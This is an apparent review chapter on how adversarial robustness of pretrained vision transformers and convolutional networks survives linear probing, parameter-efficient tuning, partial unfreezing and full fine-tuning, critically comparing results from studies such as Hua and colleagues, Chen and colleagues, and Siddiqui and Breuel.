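Hua and colleagues (CVPR 2024) measured how much robustness vision transformers inherit from pretraining and how much they learn during fine-tuning. They adapted the same robust backbone separately on clean and adversarial images. They counted the robustness that remained after clean adaptation as inherited and any gain from adversarial adaptation as newly learned.

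The study used two vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes them through layers in which attention lets each patch take in information from others. Both backbones came from ARES 2.0, a public collection of models adversarially trained on ImageNet, and were pretrained with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Adversarial fine-tuning used seven-step PGD at 8/255, and the main tests used ten-step PGD at the same budget.

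### Six ways to adapt a transformer

Besides linear probing and full fine-tuning, Hua and colleagues tested four parameter-efficient methods, each of which trains a new head and one other thing:

- Adapters are small added modules, one per layer, that compress the activations and expand them again.
- LoRA adds a correction to the matrices that compute attention. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so a 768 × 768 matrix needs about 25,000 trainable weights instead of 590,000.
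- Bias tuning trains only the constants that each layer adds to its outputs.
- Prompt tuning feeds ten extra learned vectors into every layer alongside the image patches.

### Results on Caltech256

These are Hua and colleagues' results for the Swin transformer on Caltech256. The last column is the gain from adversarial fine-tuning divided by the final robust accuracy.

| Method | Clean fine-tuning, clean / PGD-10 | Adversarial fine-tuning, clean / PGD-10 | Share newly learned |
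|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 87.89% / 0.16% | 77.35% / 49.13% | 99.7% |
| Adapters | 87.35% / 3.90% | 80.24% / 52.73% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | 87.24% / 1.49% | 77.02% / 50.25% | 97.0% |
| Biases | 88.49% / 0.79% | 79.50% / 52.43% | 98.5% |
| Prompts | 86.61% / 11.50% | 79.74% / 53.07% | 78.3% |
| Linear probing | 85.01% / 47.10% | 81.79% / 54.47% | 13.5% |

After clean fine-tuning, linear probing has 47% robust accuracy, while the next best method has under 12%. Their clean accuracies are within two points of each other. On ViT, the lead is smaller, at 23 points, with 32.72% for linear probing and 9.65% for adapters.

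Bias tuning changes only a tiny part of the network but loses almost as much robustness as full fine-tuning, so training few weights isn't enough to preserve robustness.

On both transformers, linear probing also has the highest robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning, which is surprising because it takes the least compute and is usually the least accurate method. On Swin, most of that robustness was already there after clean training. The newly learned share is larger on ViT, at 32%, so the 13% figure for Swin is specific to that backbone and dataset.

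### Why CIFAR-10 is different

On CIFAR-10, linear probing has no clear advantage. After clean fine-tuning on Swin, linear probing has higher robust accuracy than prompts (21.91% against 14.62%), but its clean accuracy is eight points lower. On ViT, LoRA has higher clean accuracy than linear probing (97.80% against 89.57%) and higher robust accuracy (21.58% against 19.87%).

Adversarial fine-tuning puts linear probing far behind. It reaches 37.30% robust accuracy on Swin, and the other five methods reach between 55.70% and 59.12%.

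Hua and colleagues put the resizing step inside the model and let the attacker change only the original 32×32 picture. This rules out one cause of the trouble with enlarged images in the convolutional-network comparisons, where the attacker could change every enlarged pixel separately. Hua and colleagues think the frozen features don't suit CIFAR-10 well enough, which would also explain the low clean accuracy.

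### What the subtraction misses

The calculation counts robustness as newly learned whenever the clean-trained model lacks it, but clean fine-tuning may destroy robustness that adversarial fine-tuning would have kept. If the fully fine-tuned model learned 99.7% of its robustness on the target task, an ordinary backbone should do about as well after the same adversarial training.

Hua and colleagues ran that test too. These are the robust accuracies on Caltech256 after adversarial fine-tuning of Swin:

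| Method | Ordinary backbone | Robust backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 34.77% | 49.13% |
| Adapters | 10.27% | 52.73% |
| LoRA | 0.28% | 50.25% |
| Biases | 1.44% | 52.43% |
| Prompts | 18.36% | 53.07% |
| Linear probing | 0.60% | 54.47% |

Under adversarial fine-tuning, the robust backbone adds 14 points of robustness with full fine-tuning and 51 with bias tuning, but almost none of the backbone's robustness survives clean fine-tuning with either method. Hua and colleagues' "inherited" robustness is therefore better read as only the part that survives clean fine-tuning. Pretraining may contribute much more than that to an adversarially fine-tuned model, either because some robustness carries over or because the backbone is easier to make robust again.

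The second table has its own problem, because adversarial fine-tuning of ordinary backbones often fails for avoidable reasons. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* reports that a fixed attack budget can keep a model from learning the task at all for much of its training. With a budget of 4/255, the ordinary Swin's validation accuracy stayed below 5% for about 10 of the 50 training epochs on Caltech256, 25 on a dataset of car models and more than 30 on one of aircraft models.

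The paper's remedy is to train on clean images for the first 12 epochs, then raise the perturbation budget steadily to its full value at epoch 37. The table gives Swin's robust accuracy at 4/255 after full fine-tuning, measured with a ten-step PGD attack with an adaptive step size.

| Backbone and attack budget in training | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed | 4.8% | 29.7% |
| Ordinary, gradually raised | 32.0% | 43.2% |
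| Robust, fixed | 56.5% | 60.1% |

Gradually raising the budget closes roughly half the gap between the two backbones, so that half is weak evidence about inherited robustness. The rest is stronger evidence, though a better schedule might shrink it further.

This also weakens Hua and colleagues' broader claim that pretraining on more data is no substitute for robust pretraining. They based the claim on CLIP, which was trained on a very large set of captioned images. Their CLIP vision transformer reached only 5.29% robust accuracy on Caltech256 after full adversarial fine-tuning. In the scheduling experiments, on the same dataset and at the same 8/255 budget, a CLIP vision transformer reached 7.29% with a fixed budget and 33.70% with a rising one.

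### Predicting when linear probing will win

Linear probing does well on Caltech256 and badly on CIFAR-10, so it would help to know in advance which to expect. Hua and colleagues suggest looking at clean accuracy. They calculate the relative difference between linear probing (LP) and full fine-tuning (FT) twice, for clean accuracy after clean training (a) and for robust accuracy after adversarial training (r):

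$$a=\frac{\mathrm{acc}(LP_{clean})-\mathrm{acc}(FT_{clean})}{\mathrm{acc}(FT_{clean})},\qquad r=\frac{\mathrm{rob}(LP_{adv})-\mathrm{rob}(FT_{adv})}{\mathrm{rob}(FT_{adv})}$$

For Swin on Caltech256, the relative difference in clean accuracy, a, is (85.01 − 87.89)/87.89, or about −3%, and the relative difference in robustness, r, is about +11%. On CIFAR-10, a is about −8% and r is −37%, so a fairly small shortfall in clean accuracy comes with a large shortfall in robustness.

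Across 51 models on five datasets, the correlation between a and r was 0.896. In general, adversarial linear probing beat adversarial full fine-tuning when clean linear probing came close to clean full fine-tuning. The maker of the leaf classifier could therefore run both clean adaptations, which take relatively little compute, before deciding which adversarial one to run.

The correlation probably looks more certain than it is. Hua and colleagues varied the training settings and compared every full fine-tuning run with every linear-probing run on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, five settings for one method and six for the other produced 30 points. These points are not independent, and five datasets are few for a general rule. Both models in each comparison were also adversarially trained, so the correlation doesn't directly predict how much robustness survives clean training.

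### The pretraining budget and stronger attacks

Linear probing can't change the backbone, so a linearly probed model should be most robust to the perturbations used in pretraining. Hua and colleagues tested this with AutoAttack on Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of 120 breeds. All the models below are Swin transformers with the 4/255 robust backbone and a randomly initialised head, adversarially fine-tuned at 8/255.

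| Method | PGD-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 24.79% | 20.1% | 42.5% |
| Adapters | 42.24% | 36.3% | 68.5% |
| LoRA | 39.24% | 32.4% | 63.3% |
| Biases | 42.75% | 35.9% | 67.3% |
| Prompts | 43.10% | 34.4% | 67.3% |
| Linear probing | 45.45% | 30.9% | 73.5% |

Linear probing is the best method at 4/255 and the second worst at 8/255. Hua and colleagues conjecture that its robustness comes mainly from the backbone, which was not pretrained at 8/255, while the other methods gain robustness at 8/255 during fine-tuning. Repeating the experiment with a backbone pretrained at 8/255 would test this directly.

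At 8/255, linear probing scores highest under PGD-10 but loses almost 15 points under AutoAttack, while the other methods lose between 5 and 9. PGD therefore overstates the robustness of linear probing more than that of the other methods at this budget. The Caltech256 figure of 47.10% after clean fine-tuning comes from the same PGD test. It would probably fall noticeably under AutoAttack, though a 35-point lead is unlikely to disappear.

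Linear probing's lead is less certain after adversarial fine-tuning. Under AutoAttack at 4/255 on Caltech256, linear probing scores 65.7%, slightly below tuning adapters (66.7%), prompts (66.3%) or biases (65.8%).

Zhao and Bagchi provide a partial check, as their robust Swin and ViT weights also came from ARES 2.0. They used the same budget for adversarial fine-tuning and testing, and ran AutoAttack on 1,000 test images. Their Swin results on Stanford Dogs were:

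| Method | AutoAttack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 32.4% | 20.2% |
| Linear probing | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| Biases | 56.9% | 29.8% |
| Adapters | 56.6% | 29.2% |

Linear probing again beats full fine-tuning by much more at 4/255 than at 8/255, which fits the conjecture. But linear probing no longer beats the parameter-efficient methods at either budget. On photographs of flowers at 4/255, full fine-tuning beats linear probing by 64.6% to 49.3%, so matching the pretraining budget doesn't guarantee that a frozen backbone will do well.

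### Starting from a robust head

Hua and colleagues used their findings to design Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI), an adversarial version of LP-FT. It first trains a linear head on adversarial images, then continues adversarial training with more of the network. Like LP-FT, it is meant to avoid the feature distortion that a randomly initialized head can cause.

With full fine-tuning in the second stage, average robust accuracy over five datasets rose from 40.04% to 46.25%, and average clean accuracy rose from 76.28% to 84.01%. On Caltech256, robust accuracy was 49.13% when fine-tuning started from a random head, 52.85% from a head trained on clean images and 55.42% from an adversarially trained head, so the clean-trained head gave more than half of the robust gain.

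The biggest improvement was on Stanford Dogs, from 24.79% to 45.57%, but linear probing alone had already reached 45.45%. The two-stage model also has the same clean accuracy and AutoAttack scores as the linear probe, so the second stage seems to have changed very little. On this dataset, the method worked mostly by preserving the result of the first stage.

### Clean fine-tuning of an ordinary transformer

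Li and colleagues (ICCV 2025) compared seven methods during clean fine-tuning, starting from a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The ViT had no adversarial pretraining, so their results don't measure how well each method preserves inherited robustness.

At a perturbation budget of 1/255, robustness on Caltech256 rose and then fell within the first few passes through the data with several methods. Methods that change the attention layers, such as LoRA and adapters, lost robustness a little more slowly than full fine-tuning or bias tuning.

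Bias tuning had the largest area under the curve for the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy during training on CIFAR-10 (0.21) and CIFAR-100 (0.10). Compacter, a kind of adapter with even fewer weights, had the largest area on Caltech256 (0.34), Stanford Dogs (0.09) and a dataset of bird species (0.15). Linear probing had the smallest area on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Stanford Dogs.

This order is almost the reverse of the one on the robust Swin backbone, where linear probing kept the most robustness and bias tuning kept next to none. The measures and budgets differ, but the starting backbones are probably the main reason. Freezing a backbone preserves whatever robustness it has, and an ordinary backbone has little. Li and colleagues' models inherit at most the slight robustness of ordinary features to very small perturbations, although they describe some methods as balancing adaptation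 with "robustness inheritance".

They also offer a mathematical reason why training more weights should reduce robustness. In their model, a classifier adds up d weak features, each with weight 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of those weights. Each feature has variance 1 and a mean of η in the direction of the correct class. They conclude that 99% accuracy requires

$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}$$

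A larger k would then let the classifier rely on weaker features, which are easier to attack. But the derivation treats the k reweighted features as if they were new and independent. If fine-tuning trains all the weights, k equals d and every weight doubles. This doesn't change the classifier's predictions, so it can't lower the required η. The experiments don't support a simple rule about the number of weights either, since linear probing trains the fewest and did worst on three of the five datasets.

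### How few weights can learn robustness

An ordinary backbone is useful for studying newly learned robustness because it has no robustness for the fine-tuned model to inherit. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, adversarially fine-tuned ordinary transformers that started with 0.00% robust accuracy. Their method makes one adversarial training pass over the data to find the weights with the largest gradients, then restarts from the pretrained network and trains only those weights.

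On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, training 3.6% of the weights in this way gave 44.41% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 43.60% for full fine-tuning and 41.58% for LoRA. Training an equally large random selection of weights gave only 11.92%, and training a selection based on gradients from clean images gave 25.36%.

LoRA's disadvantage was greater on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, where it scored 6.71%, against 18.01% for the selected weights and 18.64% for full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's restriction to low-rank changes. Learning robustness from scratch may therefore depend less on how many weights are trained than on which ones, and on whether training makes progress at all. The poor results of parameter-efficient methods on Hua and colleagues' ordinary backbones don't show that it requires many trainable weights.

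### Forty backbones with adversarial fine-tuning

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers many more networks, but only five of its 40 backbones had robust pretraining. All the fine-tuning was adversarial, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, on six small datasets. The study compares linear probing for 50 passes over the data with full fine-tuning for 5 and 50 passes. It tests each model on clean images, three kinds of adversarial perturbation, and common corruptions such as blur. Because the study includes no clean fine-tuning runs, its results can't distinguish inherited robustness from newly learned robustness, but they show when robust pretraining helps.

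Among 80 combinations of backbone and training loss, those with robust backbones took the top eight places under linear probing and the top four after short full fine-tuning. After 50 passes of full fine-tuning, the best of them ranked only ninth. This suggests that starting from a robust backbone matters most when fine-tuning itself can add little robustness.

The ranking method is somewhat suspect, however. An ordinary EfficientNet, a small convolutional network, ranked ninth under linear probing even though its accuracy averaged about 3% over all datasets and tests. A model gets credit for each model it beats on each test, however low their scores. On the adversarial tests, even a classifier that always gives the same answer would outrank one with no robust accuracy.

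Average accuracy is easier to interpret, so the table uses it to compare ordinary and robust versions of two transformers, both pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned with standard adversarial training. Each figure is an average over the six datasets and five kinds of test.

| Backbone | Linear probing, 50 passes | Full fine-tuning, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT small, ordinary | 5.7% | 28.0% |
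| DeiT small, robust | 30.4% | 37.2% |
| ViT-B, ordinary | 9.8% | 37.7% |
| ViT-B, robust | 4.8% | 25.8% |

For the smaller transformer, robust pretraining adds 25 points under linear probing and 9 under full fine-tuning, as expected if the network can learn much of the missing robustness during full fine-tuning. For ViT-B, the robust version does worse under both methods. An average of 4.8%, which includes accuracy on clean images, looks more like failed training than a weak backbone, since Hua and colleagues adversarially trained a linear head on a different robust ViT-B and reached 79% clean accuracy on Caltech256. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* allowed 140 minutes of computing time to tune each configuration, regardless of network size, which may have been too little for the larger networks.

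## What happens as more of the backbone is unfrozen

Many practitioners choose partial fine-tuning, which trains only the last few blocks and the head. In a ResNet, a block is a group of two or three convolutional layers that the network repeats many times. If robustness declines steadily with each extra block trained, every gain in clean accuracy comes with some loss of robustness, but if it holds for several blocks and then collapses, the first few can be trained with almost no loss.

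### Retraining blocks on the original task

Shafahi and colleagues divided an adversarially trained Wide ResNet into 17 blocks. They randomly reinitialized the last k blocks, trained those blocks on clean images for 20,000 updates, and attacked the result with PGD-20 at 8/255. They increased k from the last block alone to the whole network. They did this with a CIFAR-10 network and a CIFAR-100 network, each retrained on its own dataset, so the task never changed.

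Shafahi and colleagues started with networks that had 45.84% and 22.76% robust accuracy. Retraining only the final classifier and the batch normalisation layer just before it increased robust accuracy slightly, but robust accuracy dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. They concluded that robustness comes mainly from the deep features, and that a new classifier on top of those features can preserve it.

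Reinitialising a block is harsher than fine-tuning it because it erases everything the block learned in adversarial training, and training on clean images does not push the block to become robust again. Fine-tuning starts from the robust weights and may stay close to them, so the experiment probably underestimates how many blocks a user could fine-tune gently before robustness collapses.

Retraining the head isn't always free either. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, pointed out that the evidence for this came from a single model, and repeated the test on many more. They kept each backbone frozen and trained a new linear head on clean images from the original dataset for 15 epochs. Their budgets limit the overall length of the perturbation, so they aren't comparable with 8/255. These are some of the results under a 20-step PGD attack,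 with the same budget in training and testing:

| Network | Budget (length) | Original head, clean / robust | Clean-trained head, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 88.34% / 68.30% | 88.78% / 67.16% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 80.14% / 51.44% | 82.53% / 46.77% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 64.43% / 33.38% | 72.23% / 20.36% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 46.54% / 16.26% | 56.48% / 4.87% |
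| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3 | 62.83% / 38.94% | 64.06% / 34.53% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5 | 56.13% / 27.78% | 58.70% / 22.10% |

Robust accuracy fell in 18 of 19 comparisons, generally by more for networks trained against larger perturbations. At a budget of 2, the CIFAR-10 network gained 8 points of clean accuracy and lost 39% of its robustness. Neither the backbone nor the task changed, so the loss must come from the fragile weights that a head learns from clean images. Such weights may also account for some of the robustness lost when a frozen backbone moves to a new task.

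### Unfreezing blocks on a new task

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment that matters more for transfer. They fine-tuned the last k blocks of robust networks on a different dataset, starting from the pretrained weights, and attacked the results with PGD-100 at 8/255. For a Wide ResNet moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, they give these figures:

| Blocks trained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ratio |
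|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.22% | 25.23% | 0.30 |
| 6 | 86.92% | 25.38% | 0.29 |
| 8 | 90.82% | 18.54% | 0.20 |

Unfreezing six blocks instead of four raises clean accuracy by almost four points without reducing robust accuracy. Unfreezing two more raises clean accuracy by about as much but lowers robust accuracy by seven points.

Clean accuracy rises over the whole range of k, while robust accuracy rises at first and then falls to almost nothing. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern for a smaller network transferred from CIFAR-10 to SVHN. When Shafahi and colleagues trained all the weights for the CIFAR pair, with almost no penalty for changing the representation, their model had 89.07% clean accuracy and 0.61% robust accuracy.

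Robust accuracy peaks at a k above 1, even though the whole robust backbone stays intact at k = 1. Chen and colleagues attribute the early rise to clean accuracy, which robust accuracy cannot exceed. A head that fits the new task badly has low clean accuracy, and this limits robust accuracy too.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Shafahi and colleagues' linear head for the same pair of datasets had 72.05% clean and 17.70% robust accuracy, a ratio of 0.25. At that ratio, 83.22% clean accuracy would mean about 20% robust accuracy, but Chen and colleagues measured 25.23% with four blocks. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but Chen and colleagues used more attack steps, which should have lowered their figure. Perhaps training a few blocks also moves the classes further apart, so an attacker has to shift the representation further to change the answer.

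Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, had already found a similar pattern with a different network. They took a robust 56-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and trained its last layer, its last 18 layers or all 56 layers on clean CIFAR-10 images. They attacked each model with two sets of PGD images at about 8/255, one made on the model itself and the other on an ordinary network of a different design.

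| Layers trained | Clean accuracy | PGD on the model itself | PGD on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 12.0% | 63.0% |
| 18 | 84.6% | 12.5% | 81.6% |
| 56 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 31.9% |

Training the last third of the layers adds 20 points of clean accuracy and does not change robust accuracy. An ordinary backbone scored 0.0% at all three depths under PGD attacks computed against the model itself, so the 12% robust accuracy must be inherited from the robust backbone.

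The last column matters for attackers who can't see the finished model. With 18 layers trained, the model correctly classifies 96% of the perturbed images whose clean versions it gets right, compared with 35% after full fine-tuning. However, Davchev and colleagues made these perturbations on an ordinary network. An attacker who downloads the robust backbone has a much closer copy of the target, and perturbations made on it may well do more damage.

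### Batch normalisation can change a frozen layer

Batch normalisation layers make it less clear what "frozen" means. They rescale each channel of the activations:

$$\mathrm{BN}(x)=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta$$

Here c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer computes the mean μ and variance σ² from the current batch of images and updates running averages of them, which it uses at test time. The affine parameters γ and β are weights learned by gradient descent. Even when these weights are frozen, the running averages can drift towards the statistics of the new images.

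Suppose a channel has a standard deviation of 4 on the source images and 2 on the target images. If an attack shifts the activation by 1, the shift after normalisation is 0.25 with the source statistics and 0.5 with the target statistics (taking γ as 1). Updating the statistics doubles the effect of the attack on that channel, even though no weight has changed.

In the frozen part of the network, Chen and colleagues either updated the running statistics or kept the old ones. In the fine-tuned part, they either trained the affine parameters or kept them fixed. They didn't freeze the running statistics there because doing so made it hard for training to converge. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

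| Transfer | Neither frozen | Affine parameters frozen | Statistics frozen | Both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, k = 8 | 91.17% / 14.36% | 90.70% / 17.41% | 90.86% / 14.89% | 90.84% / 18.54% |
| CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, k = 6 | 93.02% / 30.22% | 92.13% / 32.22% | 89.29% / 32.22% | 88.94% / 34.53% |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN, k = 6 | 95.29% / 3.88% | 95.16% / 4.90% | 95.24% / 9.22% | 94.86% / 11.52% |
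| CIFAR-10 to SVHN, k = 5 | 93.47% / 4.71% | 93.41% / 5.64% | 92.92% / 12.45% | 92.10% / 14.16% |

Freezing both gives the highest robust accuracy in every row and triples it for SVHN. It lowers clean accuracy by at most 1.4 points, except on traffic signs, where the loss is 4 points.

For SVHN, most of the gain comes from keeping the old statistics. For the two CIFAR datasets, keeping them adds only half a point when the affine parameters are trained, and freezing the affine parameters helps more. That makes sense if CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images have similar statistics, so that updating the statistics changes little, whereas SVHN's close-up photographs of house numbers look very different from either.

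The 18.54% for eight blocks in the earlier table was measured with both kinds of freezing. Fine-tuning the same eight blocks with ordinary settings should give a result closer to 14%.

*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) also connects batch normalization layers with robustness. It found that in adversarially trained networks, the batch variance still differed from the running variance on some channels at the end of training, so the network behaved differently in training and in use. Switching to the running statistics for the last ten epochs of training could make the model more robust.

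*On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (2022) started from an ordinary network with 0.2% robust accuracy and adversarially tuned only its batch normalisation layers. Training the affine parameters without updating the statistics raised robust accuracy to 14.7%, but clean accuracy was hardly any higher than that. Updating the statistics as well raised robust accuracy to 29.5%, compared with 41.6% for adversarial training of the whole network. These layers hold very few of a network's weights but can evidently change its robustness a lot, so it is more plausible that clean training can do real damage through them.

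A later method, *TWINS* (2023), is designed to combine the benefits of old and new statistics. It trains two networks that share their weights, one using the robust backbone's statistics and the other learning its own from the target images. The method uses adversarial fine-tuning, so its results don't measure how much robustness survives clean training.

### The best number of blocks

The best k depends on the pair of tasks. On the CIFAR pair, robust accuracy is the same at six blocks as at four. In the transfer from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, it falls from 14.16% at five blocks to 11.52% at six with both kinds of freezing. Part of this difference may come from the size of the networks. The network for SVHN has 12 residual blocks and the one for the CIFAR pair has 15, so training six blocks changes a larger share of the SVHN network.

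Chen and colleagues also give results at k = 6 for several other pairs. All of these use both kinds of freezing or at least frozen affine parameters:

| Source and target | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to GTSRB | larger | 80.40% | 30.25% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | larger | 86.92% | 25.38% | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-100 to SVHN | larger | 92.83% | 17.64% | 0.19 |
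| CIFAR-10 to GTSRB | smaller | 88.94% | 34.53% | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | smaller | 94.86% | 11.52% | 0.12 |
| GTSRB to SVHN | smaller | 93.91% | 6.08% | 0.06 |

High clean accuracy doesn't mean that robustness has survived. SVHN has the highest clean accuracy of the targets and the lowest robust accuracy, whichever source the network comes from. Similarity between the two datasets isn't enough either. The traffic-sign network transfers about half as much robustness to SVHN as the CIFAR-10 network does, even though traffic signs seem closer to house numbers than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles do. One possible reason is that a network trained on a narrow set of images learns features that are less useful elsewhere. These results are for a single depth, so they don't show where each pair peaks, and Chen and colleagues left the search for the best k to future work.

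The training schedule probably matters too. Chen and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and describe settings similar to those of their source models, which started at a learning rate of 0.1, 100 times the rate Shafahi and colleagues used. Long training at a high rate can move the weights far from their pretrained values, so the peak might come at a larger k with a shorter run or a lower rate.

Li and colleagues saw robustness at 1/255 rise and fall in a similar way while fine-tuning an ordinary vision transformer. They suggest that training first fits the new, randomly initialised weights to the task, which raises both clean and robust accuracy, and then starts to learn fragile features of the target images. Robustness fell sharply over the last 10% or so of accuracy gained on Caltech256, bird species and dog breeds, but stayed fairly stable over the last 2% on CIFAR-10. Stopping early could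 therefore save some robustness without changing k, although results from an ordinary backbone are weak evidence about a robust one.

Unfreezing layers from the output backwards may not be the best approach. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, trained single layers of a robust ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, its original task. Training one layer in the second of the network's four stages caused no loss of robustness, while training one in the last stage gave the worst trade-off.

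The choice of backbone may matter more than the choice of k. Nern and colleagues reached 42.2% robust accuracy from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with linear probing alone, while Chen and colleagues reached 25.38% with six blocks unfrozen, both at 8/255. Nern and colleagues used an attack with fewer and coarser steps, but that is unlikely to explain a 17-point gap. The two networks are about the same size, so the difference most likely comes from how each was pretrained. The six-block model is still 16 points more accurate on clean images, so unfreezing a few blocks of the more robust backbone is worth trying.

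### ImageNet backbones and transformers

All the curves and tables of robust accuracy by depth above come from convolutional networks pretrained on small images. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) ran the closest ImageNet experiment in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, but they measured only clean accuracy. They fine-tuned the head plus the last 0, 1, 3 or 9 blocks of robust ResNet-50s, which have 16 blocks, on clean images from six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and three sets of small greyscale images. They used between 100 and 25,600 training images and fine-tuned 14,400 models in all.

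Training one or three blocks gave better clean accuracy than training zero or nine on all six datasets. The two CIFAR datasets, which are the most similar to ImageNet, did better with fewer trained blocks than the others. Training nine blocks may do worse because the training set is too small to fit so many free weights well, or because the learning rate of 0.1 was too high. Either way, the maker of the leaf classifier, with only a few thousand photographs, might have no reason to train more than three blocks even if robustness didn't matter.

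Unfreezing three blocks is less certain to preserve robustness in an ImageNet network. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that the middle of an ImageNet ResNet-50 matters more for robustness than that of a CIFAR-10 network, so robustness might begin to fall after fewer blocks are unfrozen.

Unfreezing more layers can't affect robust accuracy in the same way for every ImageNet backbone and task. On Nern and colleagues' enlarged CIFAR-10 images, full fine-tuning gave more robust accuracy than linear probing. Training only the last few blocks may not bring much of that gain, because the earliest filters stay frozen and can't adapt to the enlarged pixels.

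For transformers too, results are available only for linear probing, full fine-tuning and a few parameter-efficient methods. On Caltech256, the robust Swin transformer of Hua and colleagues lost almost all its robustness under both full fine-tuning and bias tuning, which changes a few weights in every layer. Training only the last few layers changes far more weights but leaves the early layers unchanged. Comparing it with bias tuning on the same backbone would show whether robustness depends more on how many weights change or on which layers they are in.

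## Which layers carry the robustness

Adapting a network to a new task changes the weights, images and classes at once. Retraining chosen layers on the original task changes only the weights of those layers, so any change in robustness must come from them.

The results of such experiments look contradictory at first. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that robustness comes mainly from the deep features. Other researchers have located it in the first few layers, and yet in one robust ResNet-18 the layer that is most harmful to disturb lies close to the output. Much of the confusion comes from the different things people mean when they say that a layer carries robustness:

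- A layer is necessary if the network loses its robustness when that layer has ordinary weights and the others keep their robust ones.
- A layer is sufficient if adversarially training it alone makes an otherwise ordinary network robust.
- A layer is safe to retrain if clean training that starts from its robust weights leaves the network robust.

A layer that is necessary for robustness can still be safe to retrain if retraining barely changes its weights. Several layers can also be sufficient together even if none is sufficient alone. The maker of the leaf classifier mainly needs to know which layers are safe to retrain, but most experiments test whether layers are necessary or sufficient.

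### Replacing early or late modules

Siddiqui and Breuel tested both properties in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*. They divided each network into six modules at the layers that reduce the image's resolution, and chose a cut-off between two modules. They then gave every module on one side random weights, retrained those modules, and kept the rest frozen. There were four versions of the experiment:

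| Starting network | Modules retrained | Training images | Property tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | before the cut-off | clean | whether early modules are necessary |
| Robust | after the cut-off | clean | whether late modules are necessary |
| Ordinary | before the cut-off | adversarial | whether early modules are sufficient |
| Ordinary | after the cut-off | adversarial | whether late modules are sufficient |

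Siddiqui and Breuel used two ResNets and two VGGs, an older convolutional design without a ResNet's shortcut connections. On CIFAR-10, they ran adversarial training for 300 epochs with seven PGD steps at 8/255 and used PGD-200 for the final test. They present the results as curves and focus more on how the layers compare than on the exact robust accuracies.

Retraining the first two modules of a robust CIFAR-10 network on clean data removed its robustness and hardly changed its clean accuracy. The other four modules kept their adversarially trained weights, so the first two are necessary for robustness. Adversarially retraining the first three modules of an ordinary network made it about as robust as retraining more modules did, but retraining only the late modules did not make it robust.

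In a finer version with ResNet-18, Siddiqui and Breuel moved the cut-off one layer at a time, and the gain levelled off after the first seven layers. They also tried every combination of modules in this network, in case a mixture of early and late ones worked better. Median robust accuracy dropped whenever the early modules lacked adversarial training.

They conclude that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness, but the evidence for sufficiency is limited. The early modules were trained against attacks on the whole network, so they learned to protect the particular late modules above them. This shows that early layers can learn to protect an ordinary classifier, but not that robust early layers will protect any layers later trained on top of them. When Chen, Liu and colleagues froze three robust blocks and trained the rest of the network on clean CIFAR-10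 images, robust accuracy was at most 18.22%.

The early layers matter less on larger images. Siddiqui and Breuel repeated the experiment on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 224×224 images, and later modules became more important. They suggest that a network has to combine information from a wider area when the object fills more of the picture. On the full ImageNet, the third, fourth and fifth modules of a ResNet-50 also contributed substantially to robustness. The training differed too, using single-step attacks at 4/255 and no clean images in the adversarial retraining, so image size may not be the only cause. Freezing only the first two or three modules of a robust ImageNet backbone may therefore not preserve its robustness.

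Reinitialisation also limits what these experiments can show about fine-tuning, as it did in Shafahi and colleagues' block experiments. Reinitialising a module is a good test of whether its robust weights are necessary, but it doesn't show whether the module would lose its robustness in a short fine-tuning run that starts from those weights.

### Joining the halves of two networks

Another way to test a group of layers is to take them from a different network. In *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, Balogh and Jelasity (2023) joined the first part of one trained ResNet-18 to the last part of another, a technique called model stitching. Both parts stay frozen. A small trainable layer between them converts the first network's features into a form the second can use, by applying the same linear map, plus a constant, at every position in the image.

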